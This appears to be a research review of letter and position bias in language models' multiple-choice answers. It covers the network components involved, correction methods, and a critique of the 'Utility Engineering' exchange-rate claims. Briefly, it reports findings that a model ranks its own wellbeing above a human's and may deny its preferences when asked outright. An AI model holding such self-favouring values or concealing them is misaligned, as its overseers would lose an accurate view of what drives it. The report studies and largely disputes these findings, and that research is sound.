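| llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

In the original order, llama-30B trails gpt-3.5-turbo by 14 points, but when every correct answer is at A, it scores higher. The problem is hard to see in the original order because each model's accuracy there is close to its average over the four positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found the same in a test for teachers, where some models avoided "D" but their overall scores hardly changed.

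Removing the letters eliminated most of gpt-3.5-turbo's unevenness, but it made llama-2-13B and llama-2-70B slightly more uneven on two of the three benchmarks. This suggests that a pull towards a letter and a pull towards a position had partly cancelled each other out in the llama models. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, so it is more useful for diagnosing the unevenness than for correcting it.

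Models of different sizes from the same family favoured different letters despite being trained on the same data, which suggests that the pull does not come simply from some letters being correct more often in that data. Telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order did not help, as the standard deviation of its accuracy across letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the standard deviation only to 4.5. Reasoning has had larger effects on position lock in newer models.

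The problem still occurs in working systems. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system for research papers that chose "D" for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers re-asked each question with the option texts in three arrangements and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy on a separate development set from 85.4% to 90.2%. Only two answers changed, and the fix does not show whether the system had favoured the letter or the last position.

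### The parts of the network

Researchers who have a model's parameters can look inside it for the source of the pull. The models in this report are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Researchers call this list, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream.

Layers contain two kinds of component. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and gives each earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time and adds stored patterns to that token's state. Information only flows forwards, so a token's state can't contain information from the text that follows it.

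After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's state by a fixed list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is that token's score. Because the state is a sum of everything the components added, the gap between two letters' scores is also a sum. If w(A) and w(B) are the fixed lists for the two letters and c(k) is what component k added, then, as long as the network's final rescaling stays the same,

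s(A) − s(B) = Σ (w(A) − w(B)) · c(k), summed over all components k.

The earlier split of the gap into content (u) and tilt (b) also applies to the contribution of each network component. When the two options swap places, the part of a component's contribution that changes sign belongs to u, and the part that stays the same belongs to b. A component can contribute to both.

Three techniques recur in the experiments. The logit lens shows which letter is ahead at a given layer by multiplying the intermediate state there by the list of numbers the network uses to score each letter, as if the network stopped at that layer. Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another to test whether the answer changes. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict something from the internal state, such as which option the model will choose. A probe can show only that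 the information is present, not that it affects the answer, which patching can test.

### From an option's content to its letter

To answer a lettered question by content, a model has to judge the options, link the best one to its letter, and raise that letter's score. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested when these steps happen in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions and a trivial task in which the prompt gave the answer ("This object is white. What color is this object?").

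One set of probes read the state at the line break after each option and predicted whether the model would choose that option. Probes trained on the science questions also worked on the color task, where they identified the winning option every time in the middle and later layers. So the models had evaluated each option before they reached the end of the prompt.

To find out whether the models had chosen a letter by the line break after the last option, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place. At that line break, a probe could still identify the winning option's place in the list, but not its letter. Just before the answer, in the late layers, the probe could identify the letter almost perfectly, but no longer the place. So the models first picked an option and then looked up its letter.

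*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described components that could do the looking up in Chinchilla, an earlier and much larger Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. On six MMLU subjects that Chinchilla was good at, just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) provided 80% of the direct push towards the correct letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into another mostly made the model give the first prompt's answer.

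Lieberum and colleagues found that some of Chinchilla's attention heads, which they call content gatherers, bring information from the correct option's text to the final token. "Correct letter" heads then use it to find the matching letter and raise that letter's score. A letter's own state contains nothing about the text it labels, since the text comes later, so these heads seem to look for the letter by its place in the list, such as second or third. They do not do this for every kind of label. A simplified version of the heads, built from questions lettered A to D, recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance when the labels were random capital letters. With numbered options, Chinchilla could not do the task well.

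Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located the last step, where the model settles on a letter, in smaller open models. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, they ran a question with the correct answer at A and again with it at B. They then copied the final token's state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Copying the state at layer 24 switched the answer to "B", mostly because of a single attention head. Heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then widened the gap between the chosen letter's score and the others. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters by about the same amount.

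When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, although the prompt contained none of them. They switched abruptly to the right letters at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. The networks therefore favour A, B, C and D by default, and later layers have to override this. A label bias can arise if the default also favours one of these letters over the others and nothing overrides that.

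### A letter favoured in advance

GPT-2, the oldest model in the census study, is the clearest case of such a default. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) tested all four sizes of GPT-2 on questions with two to five options, none of which had "A" as the correct answer. GPT-2 Large still answered "A" 97.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the data set, and GPT-2 Medium 81.5% to 97.4%. The smallest and largest versions varied much more, from 17.0% to 98.0% for GPT-2 XL. The bias persisted when the options were random words or strings of characters, so it does not depend on the options making sense.

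"A" was always first in these prompts, so the answers alone can't separate label bias from position bias. Evidence from inside the network is more useful. Li and Gao found a few stored patterns in late MLP layers that raised the score of "A", and used the logit lens to see which other words those patterns favoured. In GPT-2 Large, the top words for one pattern included "A" and "An". In GPT-2 Small, one pattern favoured "The", "This", "A", "There", "It", "In", "We" and "If", which all commonly begin English sentences. This fits what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected, that models favour "A" because it often starts sentences.

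Li and Gao then edited these patterns by subtracting the numbers for "A" and adding those for "B/C/D/E" with eight times the weight. Accuracy rose to 100% on several data sets, but this is weak evidence that the answers were already stored in GPT-2. On the two-option data set the correct answer was always "B", so switching from always "A" to always "B" would be enough to score 100%. GPT-2 Large scored 96.7% on science exam questions, which is implausible for a model with 774 million parameters. Li and Gao use "B/C/D/E" elsewhere to mean the correct letter, so the edit probably supplied the answer.

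They also found that the last one or two MLP layers favoured the correct letter over "A", but too weakly to undo the earlier layers' push towards "A". The correct answer was never "A", so a general push away from "A" would give the same result.

Larger models contain similar components without always giving biased answers. Chinchilla has "single letter" heads, which mostly attend to one fixed letter whichever answer is correct, and MLPs that help the model when one or two particular letters are correct but can hurt it otherwise. Lieberum and colleagues did not test whether these components cause errors. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also leaned strongly towards "A" at layer 20, but this lean had mostly disappeared two layers later.

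### A judgement that never reaches the letter

A biased answer can also come from a failure to link each option's content to its letter. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, when it had to give a letter. It reached 32% when Lieberum and colleagues scored the text of the options instead. The gap is small, but the 70-billion version did slightly better with letters than with text (68% against 65%). The 7-billion version also did no better than chance on a test that required no knowledge, only finding the option that matched a given token.

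Wiegreffe and colleagues designed a cleaner test. The prompt is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and every model they tested writes the correct color when it can answer in its own words. If a model fails when the colors are offered as lettered options, the letters must be the cause. Early in training, between steps 80,000 and 100,000, Olmo 7B's accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to near 100%. The gap between the correct letter's score and the other letters' scores kept growing long after that.

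GPT-2 can complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, but it often answers "A" when the same names are given as lettered options.

When a model fails to link letters to options, the option it favours has no effect on the letters' scores, so u is zero and even a small tilt decides the answer. In a survey, such a model would look indifferent after counterbalancing, even if it had a consistent preference that it could express in words. The simplest way to check for such a preference is to ask for the option's text instead of its letter. Even a model that has learned to link letters to options can have small gaps between the letters' scores on hard questions, as Wiegreffe and colleagues saw in Olmo. Smaller gaps make it easier for a tilt to change the answer.

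### Favouring the first or last option

There is less evidence about where position bias comes from. Wong and colleagues found that the internal state at the first option's label differs from the states at later labels. They suggest this is because the model has nothing to compare the first option with yet. The difference could let later layers treat the first option differently, but the experiment did not link it to biased answers. In Llama-3.2-3B the states mainly followed the order of the list, while in Qwen3-8B they also depended on the alphabetical order of the letters.

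In GPT-2, Li and Gao found attention heads that gave more weight to "A" than to the correct letter. Swapping the two weights fixed over 90% of the errors on one data set in GPT-2 Medium but had little effect on most others. GPT-2's bias therefore probably depends more on the stored patterns than on attention.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a way to remove position bias directly from the internal state of reward models, which score replies so that developers can train language models on the scores. The researchers found the directions in that state that represent "the selected answer is at position P" and deleted them. For a model based on DeBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on math questions. For a model based on Llama 8B, it stayed about the same, at 7.6 and 7.7. The example answers that defined the directions named the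 letter as well as the position, so even the DeBERTa improvement could come from correcting label bias.

Position bias also appears when models write exam questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tend to put the correct answer at "A", Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at "B", and Gemini models at "B" or "C". Without the letters, the correct answers moved towards the first position. Zheng and colleagues found that removing letters usually made models choose more evenly. Letters therefore seem to affect models differently when they write a list of answers than when they choose from one.

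A component that is active when a model gives biased answers does not necessarily cause them. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, a study of social bias, Alam (2026) found that the prompt explained 64% of the variation in a score meant to identify "bias heads", and that switching off those heads did not reduce unfair answers.

### Removing the tilt from the scores

A researcher does not need to find the source of a label bias to correct it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimate the bias from the scores of the answer labels. They take 100 questions with known answers, an equal number for each label, and average the log of the probability that the model gives each label. They then subtract these averages from the model's log probabilities on new questions:

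corrected score = log P(label) − average log P(label) over the 100 questions.

Suppose the gap between a model's "Yes" score and its "No" score is the sum of a content part, which is +1 when the right answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", and a constant tilt of −3. The gap is then −2 or −4, so the model always says "No" and gets half the questions right. Subtracting the average gap of −3 leaves +1 or −1, which gives the right answer every time. The calibration questions used to compute the average need equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, or the average would include some of the content part.

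Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on ten data sets. They measured bias as the distance between a model's answers and an even split. With two options, this distance is the amount by which the more common answer exceeds 50%. The table gives results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
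|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes/no | Base | 59.0% | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.009 |
| Reading comprehension, yes/no | Instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 88.7% | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Arithmetic, yes/no | Base | 74.2% | 86.6% | 0.203 | 0.009 |
| Arithmetic, yes/no | Instruction-tuned | 78.8% | 84.6% | 0.159 | 0.008 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, three labels | Base | 49.0% | 54.4% | 0.333 | 0.111 |
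| MMLU science and engineering, four letters | Base | 52.1% | 52.3% | 0.146 | 0.038 |
| MMLU social sciences, four letters | Base | 69.7% | 69.4% | 0.038 | 0.078 |

The reading comprehension result is the best evidence that a biased model can still judge content internally. The base model gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions. Half of the correct answers were "Yes" and half "No", so with that many identical answers its accuracy could be at most 59%, and it was 59.0%. When it gave the other answer, it was almost always right. After the correction, the base model did slightly better than the uncorrected instruction-tuned version.

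Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with their own correction, PriDe. It estimates a model's prior for each letter by rotating the options on a small sample of questions, then divides the letters' probabilities by that prior. PriDe mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was typically already among the model's top two. On MMLU, though, RBCorr barely changed accuracy, so most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors there probably came from a lack of knowledge.

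All 12 models leaned moderately towards "No" on the yes/no questions. But Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards "yes" on Braun's legal questions, so the direction seems to depend on the questions and the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this by applying a correction from one setting to another. They counted a transfer as a success if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Only 22% of transfers between data sets and 10% of those between models or between prompts succeeded. On average, a correction from another model slightly increased the bias.

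An older method estimates the pull from an empty question, with "N/A" in place of the text. Using it on the four-option questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points and made its bias much worse. The pull on an empty question can differ a lot from the pull on a real one.

### Why larger models look less biased

In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, larger models usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more evenly than their base versions. Their tilt may not be smaller, though, because a model that is better at the questions can look less biased with the same tilt. For example, a smaller and a larger model might both have a tilt of 2 towards "No". If the content part of the gap is ±1 in the smaller model, it always answers "No". If it is ±4 in the larger model, it gets every question right and its answers split evenly.

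On questions without a right answer, better knowledge doesn't widen the gap. Label bias persisted in larger and instruction-tuned models on the census questions. Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than any model in these experiments, was still position-locked on some dilemmas. Good exam results are therefore weak evidence that a model will be unbiased on opinion questions, where the content part of the gap may be small.

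RBCorr can't separate bias from opinion on opinion questions either, because it needs calibration questions with known, balanced answers. If a model agrees with most of the statements in a questionnaire, subtracting its average score for "agree" would remove that opinion along with the bias. Counterbalancing provides balance without an answer key, as do reverse-keyed items for yes/no questions.

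## Fitted utilities and the habit of always answering "A"

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders, so a pair on which a model always answered "A" counted as a tie. They interpreted such ties as indifference, but some critics suspect that the letter or the position decided the answer.

### From letters to a scale of worth

The prompt presents two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world", lists them as Option A and Option B, and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The researchers collected ten replies for each order of the options at temperature 1, or 20 per pair.

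The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test them all. The researchers tested 8,965, choosing new pairs in rounds and favouring outcomes that seemed close in worth and that they had rarely compared. They then fitted a random utility model of the kind that psychologists call Thurstonian. It gives each outcome o a worth that varies from one comparison to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

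P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one Φ(1) = 84% of the time. With variances of 2 each, that falls to Φ(0.5) = 69%. The fitting procedure looks for the 1,000 means and variances that best match the observed shares.

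Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting the favourite in randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time. The version they published at NeurIPS 2025 added a baseline that answers "A" or "B" at random, and its held-out accuracy was 50.3%. Average confidence, the share of replies that go to the more popular outcome in a pair, was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random baseline, which is about what 20 coin flips per pair produce by luck. Preference cycles made up roughly 2.5% of GPT-4o's sampled triples and a third of the baseline's, if the paper's logarithms are to base 10, as in its plot.

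These figures rule out the idea that GPT-4o answers at random. But the critics suspected that a model might answer by content when one outcome is clearly better and by letter when the two are close, and a random baseline doesn't test for that.

### Why the fit improves with model size

Across the 23 models, held-out accuracy rose with scores on the MMLU exam benchmark (a correlation of 0.76). Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. But a model that can't link options to their letters, like the smaller Chinchilla, does badly on MMLU and would also look incoherent in a forced-choice study. Some of what looks like emerging values may therefore be a growing ability to answer lettered questions.

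In the first of two relevant experiments in *Utility Engineering*, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal state after it had read a single outcome, with no second option and no letters in the prompt. For the largest of three Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Something in that model's internal state after it reads an outcome therefore does track its later choices. For small models the probes did little better than chance, which the researchers took to mean that such models don't represent utilities clearly. However, they had trained the probes on utilities derived from lettered answers. If a small model picks letters regardless of content, those utilities are mostly noise, and a probe trained on them would fail even if the model did represent utilities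 clearly.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether its free-text answer matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models' answers matched more than 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be far lower with a whole museum to choose from, so the forced-choice utilities carry over to free text. However, they failed to predict up to 40% of the answers, and the free-text answers are still replies to hypothetical questions.

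### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known result in the paper is that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. Nobody asked GPT-4o to make that trade. The researchers compared outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries are saved from terminal illness, fitted utilities as before, and then drew a curve through each country's utilities:

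U(N) = a ln(N) + c,

where N is the number of people and a and c are constants for that country. The curves fitted closely, and the researchers dropped any case with a mean squared error above 0.05. Two numbers of lives are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is

exp((c₁ − c₂) / a).

An exchange rate of 10 requires a gap between the two constants of 2.3 times a. Doubling the number of lives adds 0.69 times a, so the gap is equal to a little over three doublings. Because the exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap, it is sensitive to any change in the fitted utilities. If a wording change halved the gap, the rate would fall from 10 to about 3.2, but the ranking of the countries would stay the same.

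By the same method, GPT-4o's fitted utilities ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. The exchange rate was about 10 Christian lives to 1 atheist life, and the model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and they see the fitted rates as a way to uncover them. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues moved the exchange rates to an appendix but kept the 10-to-1 claim. They also added a relevant limitation, which is that the prompt doesn't specify a starting state of the world, so each model assumes its own. For example, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to news of a cure.

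One early critic pointed out that a reader might take the 10-to-1 claim to imply that GPT-4o would sacrifice Americans when advising on a military conflict, weight charities by nationality, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths in an American factory. The study tested none of these.

### "Always A" as a sign of indifference

Soon after the paper appeared, critics posted examples in which a model's answer depended more on the order of the options than on their content. Mazeika and colleagues replied with an appendix titled "Order Effects: A Learned Strategy to Represent Indifference", where they acknowledge that even the strongest models sometimes give the same letter in both orders. They found that on pairs where fewer than 70% of replies favoured the same outcome, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". Each model tended to favour the same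 letter across these pairs.

Their explanation is that a model with no preference still has to give a letter, so it could pick one at random each time or always give the same one. In the second case, pooling answers across the two option orders gives a 50–50 split, which correctly records the model's indifference.

They report that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without pooling. They also give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It took the car in both orders at $1,000, answered "A" in both orders at $3,000, and took the money in both orders at $10,000. Its answers changed with the amount as a sensible buyer's would, so, on this reading, "always A" at $3,000 means that the car and the money are worth about the same to it.

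In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that order effects alone don't make preferences unsuitable for utility modelling. In their view, all that matters is whether the utilities are accurate once order effects are averaged out.

### A fixed tilt produces the same answers

Another explanation fits the car example equally well. If u is how much GPT-4o favours the money based on content and b is a constant tilt towards "A", then "A" is the more likely answer in both orders whenever the size of u is smaller than b, which includes every close choice. The table compares GPT-4o's reported answers with the probabilities for an illustrative tilt of b = 4.

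| Money against the car | GPT-4o, money as A | GPT-4o, car as A | Illustrative u | Chance of "A", money as A | Chance of "A", car as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | −8 | 2% | over 99.9% |
| $3,000 | A | A | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| $10,000 | A | B | 8 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The model in the right-hand columns has the same tilt toward "A" in every row, and the tilt decides the answer only when the content gap is too small to outweigh it. The model isn't using "A" to signal anything, and it doesn't have to be indifferent to answer this way. If u were 2 at some slightly higher price, the model would choose the money 88% of the time without any tilt. With the tilt, it would answer "A" 99.8% of the time in one order and 88% in the other, and the pooled answers would favour the money only 56% of the time. The three prices that the researchers report therefore show only that the break-even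 point is somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, not that it is $3,000.

The improvement in fit is also consistent with either explanation. Write P(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Pooling averages P(u + b) and P(u − b), the chances of choosing x in the two orders. The second equals 1 − P(b − u), so the average is above one half exactly when u + b is greater than b − u, that is, when u is positive. With enough replies, pooling recovers the right favourite in every pair, however large a constant tilt is. Without pooling, the recorded favourite is wrong when the tilt favours the worse outcome and is larger than the content gap. If the tilt decided a fifth of all pairs, and chance determined which outcome came first, the recorded favourite would be wrong in about 10% of all pairs. No set of utilities could predict those errors, because they depend on which outcome the researchers listed first. Pooling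 would remove them and raise held-out accuracy, whether or not the model was using "A" to express indifference.

High accuracy after pooling also does not show how strong the preferences are, because a tilt towards "A" pulls the pooled shares towards 50%. The Thurstonian model has no term for this tilt, so it can match the flattened shares only by moving the means closer together or raising the variances. Part of a language model's apparent uncertainty about an outcome may therefore come from the tilt.

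### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If researchers have the probabilities of the two letters, they can measure the tilt towards "A" separately for every pair. Adding the gaps in favour of "A" from the two orders gives (u + b) + (b − u) = 2b, and subtracting them gives 2u. If the tilt is constant, b should be about the same size for every pair, including those where the model has an obvious favourite. If "always A" signals indifference, b should be large on near ties and shrink towards zero when the preference is clear. Twenty sampled replies can't distinguish these explanations when preferences are clear, because the answer follows the content every time whether b is 0 or 2.

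A second test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car. A tilted model would keep answering "A" until the extra money outweighed the tilt. This test could rule out exact indifference, but the model could still be treating all roughly equal offers as equal. A third test is to add a neutral answer, which an indifferent model could choose instead of "A".

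In a public exchange with Mazeika, a critic who had rerun the released code gave GPT-4o-mini a choice between saving one Muslim who would otherwise die of a terminal illness and receiving $30. The model favoured "B" in both orders, with a probability of 68% when "B" was the money and 99.999% when it was the life. Averaged over the two orders, its probability of choosing the life was 66%, low enough to fall among the uncertain pairs that Mazeika and colleagues interpret as near-indifference.

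In the arithmetic above, the gap in favour of "B" is 0.75 in the first order and 11.5 in the second, so the tilt towards "B" is about 6.1 and the content preference for saving the life is about 5.4. Without the tilt, GPT-4o-mini would choose to save the life more than 99% of the time. The model therefore had a strong preference and a stronger tilt at once, which is consistent with a fixed tilt but not with a tilt that signals indifference. The critic also found strong position biases on every other question they tried by hand.

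This is one question put to a small model, and the numbers were unstable. When the critic repeated the first order, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. Mazeika got over 95% for the life. Using 90% for the life gives a content preference of 6.9 and a tilt of 4.7, so the model would favour the life in both orders, but the tilt is still large. The calculation also assumes that the effects of content and tilt add up. Still, it agrees with Bhatt and Ivanova's finding that a heavily tilted base model had judged most factual questions correctly.

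### A choice between lives or a comparison of news

The same critic had a second objection, which would stand even if pooling solved the problem of order. Asked why it chose the $30, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the money would be a tangible benefit and that saving one life gave too little context. The explanation didn't suggest that taking the money would let the person die. The critic concluded that the model was comparing two pieces of news. People recover from serious illnesses every day, so news of one more recovery changes little, but an unexpected $30 is a pleasant surprise. Explanations that a model writes after its choice are weak evidence of how it chose, as Mazeika pointed out in reply, so the critic also tested the idea by rewording the prompt.

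The new template stated what would happen to the side not chosen. The original offered 600 Christians saved or 500 Muslims saved. The reworded version added that the 500 Muslims would die under the first option and the 600 Christians would die under the second. On the paper's own interpretation, the two versions mean the same thing. With the new wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the life over the $30 more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. When the critic reran the whole terminal-illness experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, though the gaps did not disappear. The critic concluded that a model's rankings might survive a change of wording but the sizes of the gaps did not, so an exchange rate measured with one wording is weak evidence about any other situation.

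Mazeika answered that the prompt was meant to compare the states of the world that a piece of news implies, and that saying explicitly that the other group dies describes a different state. On that view, one would expect different utilities. He could not reproduce the $30 result, and he said that in this experiment the models ranked nearly all the money outcomes, which the researchers had included as a measuring stick, at the bottom anyway.

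The critic replied that this answer undermines the paper's description of its result. If the utilities measure how good a piece of news is, then "valuing" American lives less may only reflect what the news implies. Learning that a Nigerian was cured of malaria is good news, because malaria is common in Nigeria. Learning that an American was cured of malaria is less good, because it implies that an American caught it, which might point to an outbreak. An unbiased person might also prefer the news about the Nigerian. Mazeika said that terminal illness exists in every country and carries no such implication. He also said that adding the words "who would otherwise die" had made little difference to the size of the utilities. They did not settle whether the published figure came from prompts with those words, or why saying outright that the other group would die shrank the gaps if the original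 wording already implied it.

The claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's has a similar problem. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the critic found that the model valued a year of healthy life far more when it went to "you" than when it went to "you" described as an AI assistant, and even less when it went to an AI assistant with no mention of "you", so the model may not have taken "you" to mean itself.

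Mazeika and colleagues had checked robustness by asking the questions in seven languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the question, replacing "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placing the question after long stretches of programming work. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across these variations, so they are unlikely to be purely an artefact of the letter "A". But when outcomes differ greatly in worth, the correlation can stay high even if the small differences between nationalities change a lot, and the exchange rates depend on those small differences.

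Mazeika conceded that a model doesn't have one utility function for all circumstances. He also said that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering, and he compared the two conditions to fast and slow thinking in people. He said the paper would include this result, but the conference version repeats the 10-to-1 figure and doesn't include the experiment. If the result holds, the 10-to-1 rate describes GPT-4o's immediate one-letter answers and would not predict its advice after it had thought about a case.

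### Repeats on newer models

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities for religions, animal species, countries and policies on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 combinations of model and topic and never fell below 0.889, so the original finding wasn't peculiar to the models of 2024. Accuracy was highest for religions (0.986) and lowest for policies (0.921). Three of the four topics used numbers of lives saved, so part of the accuracy may reflect that models prefer saving more lives to saving fewer. The policy questions had no such numbers, and accuracy on them was still high.

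Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They set four writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three models compared the resulting texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Text written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The utilities predicted the models' other choices on the same kind of question but had no detectable effect on their work. The incentive was weak, since the model received nothing either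 way, but the result counts against reading fitted utilities as goals that drive behaviour in general.

Zhou and Ackerman showed every pair of texts to the judges in both orders. In their methods section, they describe no such step for the preference questions and state only that the fits follow the framework of Mazeika and colleagues. Their accuracy figure can't distinguish between the two readings of "always A" anyway, since both predict a good fit once the orders are pooled.

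In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied how much was at stake in steps, much as the car example does with money. They took outcomes from the original list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. People and GPT-5.5 checked the resulting seven-version ladders, and 100 remained. Each version was then compared with the same 30 statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it, so its win rate against that alternative should never fall from one version to the next. Ajayi and colleagues counted a curve as coherent only if it did not fall at any of the six steps between versions.

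| Model | Coherent curves, reasoning off | Coherent curves, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are, and that reasoning matters more than size. The mid-sized model did best in both conditions. The gap between these results and a held-out accuracy above 90% is smaller than it seems, because a curve must hold at all six steps to pass. If each step independently held 86% of the time, only 40% of curves would pass. Some curves also pass trivially, because an outcome that wins or loses at every step never shows a fall. The test is best read as a sign of how often small inconsistencies occur, and it is stricter than predicting single pairs.

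Ajayi and colleagues ran ten trials with the options in each order, at temperature 0, and merged them into one win rate. At that temperature the ten replies in one order should be nearly identical, so most win rates should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, with 50% for a pair on which the model gives the same letter in both orders. A constant bias toward one letter can't make the pooled win rate fall as u rises, because the pooled rate rises with u whatever the size of b. A series of win rates that starts at 0%, stays at 50% for several steps and then reaches 100% passes the test.

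A fall could therefore mean that the model preferred the weaker version of the outcome, or that its tilt changed between steps. If the content gap rises from 3 to 4 while the tilt rises from 2 to 5, the win rate drops from near 100% to near 50% even though the model likes the outcome more. The merged figures don't distinguish these cases, but separate win rates for each order would, because a change in tilt moves the two rates in opposite directions and a change in preference moves them together.

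## Adding a neutral answer to forced choices

If a model answers "A" in both orders of the options only to express indifference, it should switch to a neutral option, such as "no preference", if one is offered. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) added a neutral option to the experiment behind the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.

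### One life against another

Khan and colleagues paired the 11 countries from the original exchange-rate analysis in every combination. For each pair, GPT-4o rated its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from the other. One version used a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" at 3. The other used the same scale without the midpoint. Each pair appeared in both orders, and each question ran three times at temperature 1, for a total of 330 ratings per scale. To score a country, the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaged all the comparisons involving it.

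On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with binary choices. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the question format. They use the experiment to illustrate how a researcher could get either result by choosing the scale.

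Position lock can't explain the unequal scores on the four-point scale. A model that always answered 2 ("Somewhat prefer Option A") would give a country 0.67 whenever it was Option A and 0.33 whenever it was Option B, so every country would average 0.50. Chance could explain small gaps, though. Each country's score is the average of 60 ratings, and if GPT-4o had picked at random between the two "somewhat" answers, the scores would typically have differed from 0.50 by about 0.02.

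The experiment covers one model and differs from the original in several ways. Khan and colleagues used rating scales instead of binary choices, always compared one life with one life and, as they note, averaged the ratings instead of fitting a curve for each country. The five-point scale is also coarse, so a model with a slight lean might choose "No preference" because the lean is too weak for "Somewhat prefer".

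But an exchange rate of 10 is more than a slight lean. It implies that GPT-4o should prefer saving one Japanese person over one American as strongly as it prefers saving ten Americans over one. Unless GPT-4o barely cares whether ten people live or one, answering "No preference" contradicts the fitted utilities. The 330 identical ratings also don't look random, despite the paper's title.

### Format shifts and differences between countries

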